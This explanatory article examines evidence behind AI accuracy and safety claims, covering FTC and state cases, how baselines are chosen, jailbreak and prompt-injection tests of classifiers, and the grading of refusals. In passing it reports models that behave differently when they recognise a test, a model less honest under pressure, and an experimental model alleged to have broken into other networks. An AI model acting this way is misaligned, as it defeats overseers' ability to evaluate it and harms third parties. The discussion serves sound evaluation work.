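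Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, with no blog posts, Wikipedia articles or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The 98.3 percent was a real result, but it was for academic text. Workado ran no tests on the marketing copy that its customers submitted. The students did test the model on non-academic text, and they reported a best overall accuracy of 74.5 percent. It recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-generated passages.

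When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called the 53 percent an "accuracy rate". Chris Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison is not quite right, because a coin would also wrongly flag half of all human-written text. The model missed nearly half of the AI text, but if the 74.5 and 53.2 percent figures come from the same test, and that test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, it wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of the human texts.

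The coin comparison is worded more carefully in the complaint than in the announcement. The complaint applies it to a marketer who has AI-generated copy and wants to know whether a detector would flag it, and for that person the comparison is fair. A teacher with a pile of essays would care at least as much about the 4 percent. Either way, 98 percent was far from true for the text that customers actually had. The legal question was only whether Workado could support its number, but the FTC still needed a baseline to make the problem clear, because "53 percent" means little to most people until it is compared with a coin flip.

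Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 bars the company from making claims about how well any AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep records that amount to a decent checklist for any AI accuracy claim. These include the test data and its source, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, the reasons for thinking that the test data resembles real use, the full statistical results, and any evidence that contradicts the company's claims. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement. It paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

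Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools for independent testing. The FTC agreed that evidence can include independent tests, but it declined because it thought the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish on its website how effective its tools are, and the FTC declined that too.

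The FTC apparently planned something close to this. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, though one of its definitions still refers to a provision on a "Public Statement". The FTC's letters contain no explanation for the omission. Without that duty, Workado's customers can't inspect the evidence that the FTC can.

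### Weapons scanners, face recognition and hospital notes

Three settlements from late 2024 dealt with other kinds of promises. Evolv Technologies sold AI security scanners to schools and stadiums and advertised them as better than metal detectors at finding weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and set off alarms for ordinary school items. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. Its advertising is a useful example because it named a baseline, metal detectors. A school choosing between the two machines needs figures for missed weapons and false alarms on both, because a scanner can improve one figure by doing worse on the other.

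IntelliVision advertised that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this and that the software was trained on images of about 100,000 people, rather than the millions of faces it advertised. To support a claim of "zero bias", which means equal performance across groups, the company would have needed error rates for each group, not just an overall accuracy figure.

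The third case came from Texas. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such measure it uses in its marketing. Disclosure fits the problem because the rate depends heavily on which errors the company counts as severe and who looks for them.

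### What the FTC pursues in 2026

The FTC's leadership and priorities changed in 2025. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) traces the shift to a January 2025 executive order and the AI Action Plan that followed in July. Under the plan, the agency was to review its earlier investigations and orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation.

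The FTC's main reversal so far came in December 2025, when it set aside its order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate customer reviews. Under earlier leadership, the FTC had argued that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people. It set the order aside because it had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

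The FTC still pursues false claims about what a product does. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases since 2024 over exaggerated AI claims. The thirteenth, in May 2026, concerned three marketing firms that told small businesses their "Active Listening" service used AI to pick up conversations from smart devices and target advertisements accordingly. The FTC alleged that the service collected no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists. The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total. DiResta also describes judgments of $15.7 million against FBA Machine, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay, and $18 million against Air AI. Both cases involved promises of income. In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs.

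A developer who advertised a refusal rate without testing it would be making the kind of claim the FTC still pursues. A complaint that a model is dangerous because criminals could misuse it would conflict with the reasoning of the Rytr decision. But none of the cases in DiResta's review concerns how safely a chatbot behaves, and seven of the last eight in DLA Piper's count involve claims made to other businesses. Action on safety promises to families is coming from the states instead.

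### The state suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, with further claims such as negligence and public nuisance. Its complaint opens with an image from OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." The Florida Attorney General calls several kinds of statement deceptive:

- assurances that ChatGPT is safe to use, including that safety is "core to our mission"
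- claims that it can carry out complex tasks
- the impression that it has gone through adequate safety testing
- the use of "I" and emotional language, which makes it seem human

The complaint also objects to what OpenAI left out, chiefly warnings about self-harm, addiction and violence.

The statement about the company's mission is the weakest target because it describes an aim, which a court could well treat as puffery. The claim about testing is much more specific. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. It adds that OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". If OpenAI led customers to believe that it had tested the model thoroughly, internal records could show whether it had, and nobody would have to measure how dangerous ChatGPT is.

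The evidence on danger is more mixed. Much of it consists of individual cases, such as that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged him. Florida also cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who posed as teenagers and received detailed plans for drug use and self-injury after a brief warning. A few documented conversations can refute a promise that something never happens, but they can't show how often it happens or whether teenagers would be safer with another chatbot or none. Some of the percentages in the complaint cover a group of chatbots that included ChatGPT, so they don't give a rate for ChatGPT alone.

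One item Florida cites does have a baseline. In a randomised study, members of the public assessed written medical scenarios, and those who used AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, were no better at identifying the condition than a control group. This result is similar to the soap finding. It bears directly on advertising that presents ChatGPT as a help with health care, but much less on the safety of teenagers.

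Florida argues that OpenAI's statements were false or misleading. It doesn't base its deception count on a lack of prior evidence, as the FTC could in Workado. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the state could probably have made that argument too. Doing so would have shifted attention from whether ChatGPT is safe, which is hard to prove either way, to what OpenAI knew when it called ChatGPT safe. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists the orders the state wants from the court. They include a bar on misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and limits on collecting minors' data, but not a requirement to test ChatGPT against a baseline.

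Eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Six of them had already joined Florida in a letter from the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), which accused OpenAI of losing control of an experimental model that broke into other companies' networks. The suits repeat much of Florida's case and add that incident. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the states allege that OpenAI undermined safety for profit while misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

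OpenAI points to its protections for young users, including ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes the company describing safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. The phrase states what the safeguards are meant to do, but most parents would take it to mean that they work. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures could be accurate and still be weak evidence of safety, because the harm in these lawsuits falls on a small number of heavy users, whose use an average doesn't show.

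The new version complicates the states' case because all their allegations may predate it. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current ChatGPT is any less dangerous. According to Fortune, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the teen protections fail in practice. The group wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company has a safe version for them. News coverage up to late October mentioned no ruling in any of the nine suits.

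## Choosing the baseline for an AI safety claim

Plain soap was an unusually convenient baseline because it was both the product without its active ingredient and the cheap alternative. For an AI safeguard, these are two different baselines. The first is the chatbot with its safeguard switched off, which may block very little, so beating it can be more like beating unwashed hands than beating plain soap. The second would be something like a keyword filter, or a short instruction telling the model to decline dangerous requests.

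Developers and researchers also use four other baselines, and each one suits a different claim.

| Baseline | Claim it can support | What it hides | How a developer could make it flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the safeguard | The safeguard stops attacks that would otherwise work | Whether something cheaper would do as well | Pick attacks that nearly always beat the bare model |
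| Keyword filter or short instruction | The safeguard is worth its extra cost | How much harm gets past both | Write a careless filter |
| Developer's previous model | The new model is safer than the old one | Whether safety work or general improvement made the difference | Go back to a weak model |
| Rival's model | The product is safer than a competitor's | Differences in settings and filters | Test the rival's model without its filters |
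| Person with a search engine | The model adds little danger to what is already available | Harms that don't come from information | Recruit people who would succeed, or fail, either way |
| Chance | The system does better than guessing | Whether it is good enough to rely on | Quote a score without saying what guessing would earn |

The choice of baseline should depend on the wording of the claim. If an advertisement says only that a safeguard "blocks attacks", the same model without the safeguard is the natural first choice. The cheap safeguard should come second, because a buyer also wants to know what they get for the extra money.

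### Constitutional Classifiers with and without

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a detailed with-and-without comparison of its Constitutional Classifiers, language models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block forbidden content. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and especially "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then trains the classifiers on examples of each kind generated by another model.

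Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sent the same attacks, aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and less than 5 percent of the time with them (4.4 percent according to Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The classifiers raised refusals by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing required by 23.7 percent.

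The baseline model already had some protection, because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests. The result therefore supports the claim that classifiers add a lot of protection beyond refusal training, at least against these attacks.

The baseline depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The researchers dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse. This makes sense, since a prompt too garbled for any model to answer doesn't test a safeguard, but it also raises the baseline figure. On a different set of attacks, which people had written while trying to break an earlier version of the classifiers, the success rate was about 16 percent for the helpful-only model and 14 percent for the model with refusal training. Adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. The researchers think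 the first two figures were low because the attackers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, which left little harmful content in the answers. The classifiers therefore reduced the success rate by about 82 percentage points on one set and 13.5 on the other, though the relative reduction was around 95 percent on both.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to training a classifier, which was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions to act as one. They tried three versions: instructions alone, instructions to reason step by step, and instructions with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and used less computation than all three. For a buyer, this comparison is arguably more useful than the fall from 86 percent, because it shows that the special training was worth doing. However, although the simple versions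 were easy to build, they took a lot of computation to run, and none was a keyword filter.

### The successor and the 2026 system cards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which reads each reply together with the question that prompted it. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes the suspicious 5.5 percent to a full classifier. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic in a month-long trial, and Anthropic says it adds about 1 percent to the computation required. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks.

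Most of these results use the previous generation of classifiers as the baseline instead of the unguarded model. The measure has also changed, to serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack attempts, a rate that fell from 0.019 to 0.005. The new figure is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced about four. The old and new systems also guarded different Claude models. In a footnote about an intermediate version, the researchers acknowledge this kind of mismatch and argue that it matters little because the classifier provides most of the protection. That is plausible, but testing both systems on the same model would have settled the question.

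The measured improvement in the refusal rate depends heavily on the baseline. The paper compares the new system's rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, a nearly eightfold reduction. But the researchers also rebuilt the old system, and that version refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Compared with the rebuilt version, the reduction is about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The paper reports all of these figures, so an attentive reader can make each comparison, but an advertisement would include only one.

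The probe also raises the standard for a low-compute baseline. Used alone, it stopped almost as many attacks as a dedicated classifier and took almost no compute to run, though it flagged harmless science questions more often. A developer who advertises a compute-heavy classifier should now have to show that it beats a probe.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards include attack success rates with and without safeguards for prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or document hijacks an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer). According to VentureBeat, attacks on the browser agent of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows a much smaller reduction. VentureBeat reports that when that model operated a graphical interface, the attackers' success rate after 200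 tries was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

The safeguards may have improved between the two cards, but the May figures also measure success per attempt, while the February figures measure at least one success in 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 63 percent of attackers would succeed within 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a persistent attacker may still have a much higher than 0.5 percent chance of success.

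### Older models, rivals, search engines and chance

Comparing a new model with an older one is easy, but a developer can easily skew the result by choosing which older model to use. In the May card, Opus 4.8 had an unguarded hijacking rate of 31.5 percent, which was better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50.7 percent but worse than the 5.9 percent for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. Developers can also use such comparisons to disclose weaknesses, as Anthropic does in reporting that its later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

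Claims such as OpenAI's "industry-leading" protections need a comparison with rivals, but published figures rarely allow one. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, which gives a robustness score (higher is better) for known attacks through connections to outside services. Anthropic gives attackers' success rates (lower is better) on several kinds of system. A developer who runs its own comparison gets comparable figures, but it also chooses the settings, and could test its own product with every filter on and the rival's with none.

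The search engine is the right baseline for claims about how much danger a model adds. Anthropic defines its threshold for dangerous help with weapons relative to "non-AI baselines (e.g., search engines or textbooks)". A model that repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook might fail a refusal test and still leave a would-be attacker no better off. But the result of a comparison with search engines depends heavily on who takes part. An expert may need no help and a complete beginner may fail even with it, so a trial of either group alone could make the model look harmless. Search engines now often return AI-written answers, which contaminate the comparison much as stray triclosan did in Ley's trial. This baseline is also no use for harms that have little to do with information, such as a chatbot's effect on a depressed teenager.

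Chance is a low bar, but some published scores don't clear it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, which gives

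F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

Refusal figures have the same weakness, since a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate.

### Scores that rise with general capability

New models tend to be better than old ones at nearly everything, so it is hard to know what a higher safety score means. To measure this problem, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the first principal component of those results, the weighted sum on which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability,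 with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues note that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college admission tests, correlate with each other about as strongly. A developer could raise such a benchmark score by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

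On jailbreak tests, by contrast, more capable models did slightly worse, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of attack. For 2024 models, a claim about resisting jailbreaks was therefore less open to this objection than a claim about truthfulness.

A capability-matched baseline is a model of equal general ability that lacks the safety measure. The closest match available is the same model without its safeguard, much like the vehicle control in a soap trial, which is the same soap without the antibacterial ingredient. To compare different developers' models, a tester can plot safety against capability for many models and measure how far the advertised one is above the trend. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test, its predecessor scored 60, and other models of the new one's ability average 78. The developer can truthfully say that the score rose by 20 points, but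 perhaps only two of those points came from its safety work.

Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of holding the model constant will last, because in research on corrupted images, early measures controlled for capability and later studies drifted away from them. They would rather build the control into the test. Their example of a test without it is the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. The score adds a term for calibration (whether answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time) to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across models, it correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score is therefore fine for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but misleading for ranking models.

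Matching answers a narrower question than some buyers have. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes about medicines, its users are safer whatever the reason, and "safer than our last model" may be true. But capability also brings dangers. In the same study, knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons rose steeply with capability.

Later studies have found both patterns. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked 23 models to plan tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife near a child. Among 18 open models of very different sizes, the share of plans that were workable ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, but the share that avoided danger, whether or not they were workable, stayed between 38 and 57 percent. The share that were both workable and safe was close to the product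 of these two shares. Larger models therefore looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked. But three proprietary models that reason before answering avoided danger in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between general capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower on safety. But *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-use agents were generally safer, and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models, found fewer violations in newer and larger ones. Whether safety scores rise with capability seems to depend on the benchmark, so a developer can't assume that the two are unrelated on its own benchmark. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation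 with every new safety test, which takes little work once the scores exist.

### Test the configuration that is sold

Much of the evidence for triclosan soap came from testing soaps with triclosan concentrations that shops mostly didn't sell. AI developers can make the same mistake of testing something other than what they sell, because a product is a model plus its filters, instructions and settings, and each of these can change the result. The tested version with the safeguard should be exactly what customers get, but the baseline can be a version that isn't sold.

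Anthropic's first classifier paper reports results for two versions of its system, which readers can easily confuse. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused at random at that rate would also stop 44 percent of attacks on the first try, though repeating the request would soon defeat it. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later version, which Anthropic tested only with automated attacks in the paper. When Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025, four participants got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, and one of them did so with a universal jailbreak.

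Small faults in deployment also matter. During the prototype test, an error let participants receive up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. As a result, one participant briefly appeared to have a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

The same problem arises when a developer sells one model in several forms. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that divert some requests to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that such safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 percent in independent tests. A developer could advertise the higher capability score alongside the guarded model's safety record, although no single product offers both. Anthropic's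 July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a smaller difference between the claude.ai website, where safety instructions improve the handling of harmful requests, and the bare model that businesses reach through the programming interface. A safety figure from the website would overstate what those businesses get unless they add their own instructions.

### Fix the baseline before seeing the results

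A developer that chooses its baseline after the test will usually find one that makes its product look good, because there are six kinds of baseline and several versions of each. It can do this without being dishonest, since there is nearly always a reasonable argument for the comparison that came out best. Developers can prevent this by writing down the baseline, its version and settings, the attacks, the number of tries and the main measure before running any tests, and filing the plan somewhere that records the date.

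Wang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Among their first seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless behaviour did worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A company that picked its seven rivals after seeing the scores could easily present a strong pattern that isn't there. Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage, but nobody independent dated the notes, so they call their findings exploratory. Companies that advertise their models' safety should meet at least that standard.

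The same discipline should apply to setting a safeguard's thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, and the attacks behind the headline figure seem to come from that dataset. This probably had little effect on the result, since there were only a few settings to adjust, but a test set not used for tuning would remove the doubt.

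A fixed plan can go out of date when a new kind of attack appears. The developer can then add a comparison, as long as it labels the new comparison as an addition and still reports the original.

### The danger of running an unguarded model

A with-and-without test requires running the model without its safeguard. Developers already do this, so for most tests they would have a weak case for objecting that the safeguard exists to prevent it. Anthropic used helpful-only models to generate training examples and to set the standard for what counts as a harmful answer. In the 86 percent comparison, the "unguarded" model was the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet that customers were using at the time.

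Testers can also limit the danger. For the participants who attacked the prototype, Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves. Testers can run an agent in a sealed environment with fake accounts and files. The company can keep the answers private and publish only the rates. Someone could still steal or misuse the unguarded model, but a developer that keeps one for research has to guard against that anyway.

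The objection is much stronger when the outcome is harm to real users. No one should randomly assign teenagers to a chatbot without its self-harm protections, just as the FDA did not want hospital patients to go without an antiseptic. The baseline should instead be the best protection already in use, and developers should test whether the new safeguard improves on it. A developer could introduce the safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison and nobody loses a protection they already had.

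## Testing a claim that a model refuses harmful requests

When a developer advertises that its model "refuses 91 percent of harmful requests", testing the model with and without its safeguard shows how much of that figure comes from the safeguard. In an invented example, the developer sends 1,000 harmful prompts to the model with the safeguard on, and the model refuses 910. It sends another 1,000 with the safeguard off, and the model refuses 880. The advertised 91 percent is accurate, but the safeguard added only 3 percentage points, because the model's ordinary training already made it decline most of these requests.

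The developer could make the same 3-point difference sound better by saying, truthfully, that the safeguard stops a quarter of the harmful prompts that would otherwise get an answer, since the number answered fell from 120 to 90. Both descriptions are accurate only if the difference is real, and almost every step of the test can create or hide a difference of that size.

### Choosing the requests

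The tester first has to define a harmful request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts 300 requests on ten sensitive topics into five levels, from clearly safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones. A developer that counts only the top level as harmful will probably report a high refusal rate even without its safeguard, which leaves little room for the safeguard to raise it. If the developer also counts the borderline level, the rate will fall, and some refusals it treats as successes will look like mistakes to other people.

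No definition of a harmful request will satisfy everyone. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and gave "harmlessness" as an example of a concept with contested definitions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that only 38 percent of 210 safety benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. A developer can at least use its own published usage policy to define harmful requests, and have people label the requests before any model answers them.

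The definition of a harmful request should include severity. A 91 percent refusal rate is reassuring if the other 9 percent are requests for rude jokes, but alarming if they are the most dangerous requests in the set. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

According to Bean and colleagues, 12 percent of benchmarks sampled all their questions from whatever data was easily available, and another 27 percent sampled some of them that way. About four in ten reused material from earlier benchmarks, which a model may have seen in training. A model that has learned to refuse 1,000 well-known prompts may do worse on new ones.

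Requests from real use are a better source than invented ones because they are more realistic, but the way a tester selects them can bias the comparison. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some taken from real use and some written by people trying to break the model, and says that Astra handled them more safely. If a tester picks requests because the old model mishandled them, the old model's original answers will necessarily score badly. Models' answers vary from one try to the next, so even a second run of the old model would look like an improvement. The tester should select requests without looking at how either model answered.

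Any fixed set of requests overstates protection against people who adapt after a refusal, and 89 percent of the benchmarks in Yu's review use fixed sets.

A model's refusal rate depends on which requests are tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large gap, because even with only 100 independent requests per model, the 95 percent interval for the improvement would run from about 21 to 44 points. But the test covered only difficult requests about one subject, so an advertisement claiming that Astra "refuses 91.5 percent of harmful requests" would go beyond what the test measured.

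### Running the model with and without its safeguard

The two arms of the test should differ only in the safeguard. Both should use the same model version, instructions and settings, and run over the same days, since developers update hosted models without much notice. Yu and colleagues recommend recording all of this, including the exact version of any AI grader.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking the model each question several times and averaging the results. In his worked example, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the choice of questions also adds error. Miller advises against making the results look more stable by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how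 much its answers vary, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the final estimate noisier.

A harder problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests and warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same concern applies to refusals. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, and by the same amount in both arms, the advertised 91 percent is too high, but the measured gain from the safeguard may still be roughly right.

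### Grading the answers

Many answers are neither refusals nor full compliance. A model may decline the request and then give half of the dangerous information anyway, or it may answer only the harmless part. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale:

1. The model answers directly.
2. It hedges, leaves out key details or offers a safe alternative.
3. It clearly refuses.
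4. It refuses and cites a policy.
5. It shuts down the conversation, lectures the user or refuses even safe related requests.

The second grade is awkward because it covers both a watered-down answer that is still dangerous and a safe alternative that is probably the best response available. A tester who counts only refusals will penalise a model for the safe alternative. Anthropic avoids this by reporting a "harmless response rate" for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI similarly counts "safely completing" an unsafe request as a success. These measures are better than counting refusals, but they require the grader to judge what is harmful, which is harder than recognising a refusal.

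Software that searches for stock phrases can't make that judgement, and it no longer detects refusals reliably. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 percent of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and explain their reasons. Such software would miss more of the newer models' refusals and make those models look less safe than they are.

Tests that compare a model with and without a safeguard are open to the same error. A safeguard that blocks a request often returns a fixed message, which any grader will recognise. Without the safeguard, the model declines in its own words, and a grader will miss some of those refusals. The test then overstates how much the safeguard increases refusals.

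### Checking the grader against people

Most testers now use another AI model as the grader, because people are slow and expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how the grader's mistakes distort the result. In terms of refusals, let *s* be the share of true refusals that the grader recognises and *f* the share of actual answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. Then

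measured rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a sample of answers that the AI grader has also graded. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes in both arms, the measured gain is smaller than the true one. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, correcting for these mistakes changes the example's 91 and 88 percent to 94.7 and 90.7 percent, and the gain rises from 3 points to 4.

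Grading errors are a much worse problem when they differ between the arms. Suppose the safeguard has no effect, and the true refusal rate is 92 percent with or without it. The grader recognises 97 percent of the guarded model's refusals but only 94 percent of the unguarded model's, and it mistakes 20 percent of answers for refusals in both arms. The measured refusal rates will be about 91 percent with the safeguard and 88 percent without it, and the whole three-point difference will come from grading errors.

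*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found errors of this size in practice. It compared two models on maths and biology exam questions, using AI graders whose marks could be checked. On maths, the true difference between the models was 0.3 points, but one grader's raw marks showed a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction. On biology, the graders were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them produced a confident result with the wrong sign. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, so people should check the grader separately on each arm.

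The check also has to be larger than testers may expect. If people label 100 refusals and 100 answers from the guarded model and find the error rates used above, the corrected rate of 94.7 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, mostly because of uncertainty about *s*. That is too wide to establish a gain of 3 points. For a claim that a company plans to advertise, it may be simpler to have people read all 2,000 answers, which would take one person about a week at a minute each.

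The percentage of cases in which an AI grader agrees with people often overstates the grader's reliability. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI grader and two experts assessed 100 counselling dialogues for harm, and the grader matched the human labels 78 to 87 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for none, 1 for perfect), was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most answers belong in one category. If 90 percent of a model's responses are refusals, a grader that labels everything a refusal will agree with people 90 percent of the time and have a kappa of zero. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) used the majority vote of five AI graders and reports a stronger result, with 92 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.82 on 500 responses.

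People don't always agree with each other either. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared three annotators in pairs, using a five-point severity scale. On average, two annotators gave the same score 81 percent of the time for a model's reasoning and 84 percent for its final answer. The AI graders agreed with the people slightly more often than the people agreed with each other. *Omni-SafetyBench* found that most disputes over harm concerned borderline severity or cultural context, and attributed only 13 percent to clear mistakes by the AI. Better graders won't settle those borderline cases, so the developer should report the result under both a strict and a lenient reading, and claim a gain only if it appears under both.

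### Over-refusal

A safeguard can raise the refusal rate simply by making the model more likely to refuse any request, so the test also needs harmless prompts. Sources differ on which refusals of harmless requests count as over-refusal. Anthropic defines it as refusing benign prompts in general. The grading instructions in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) restrict it to refusing prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

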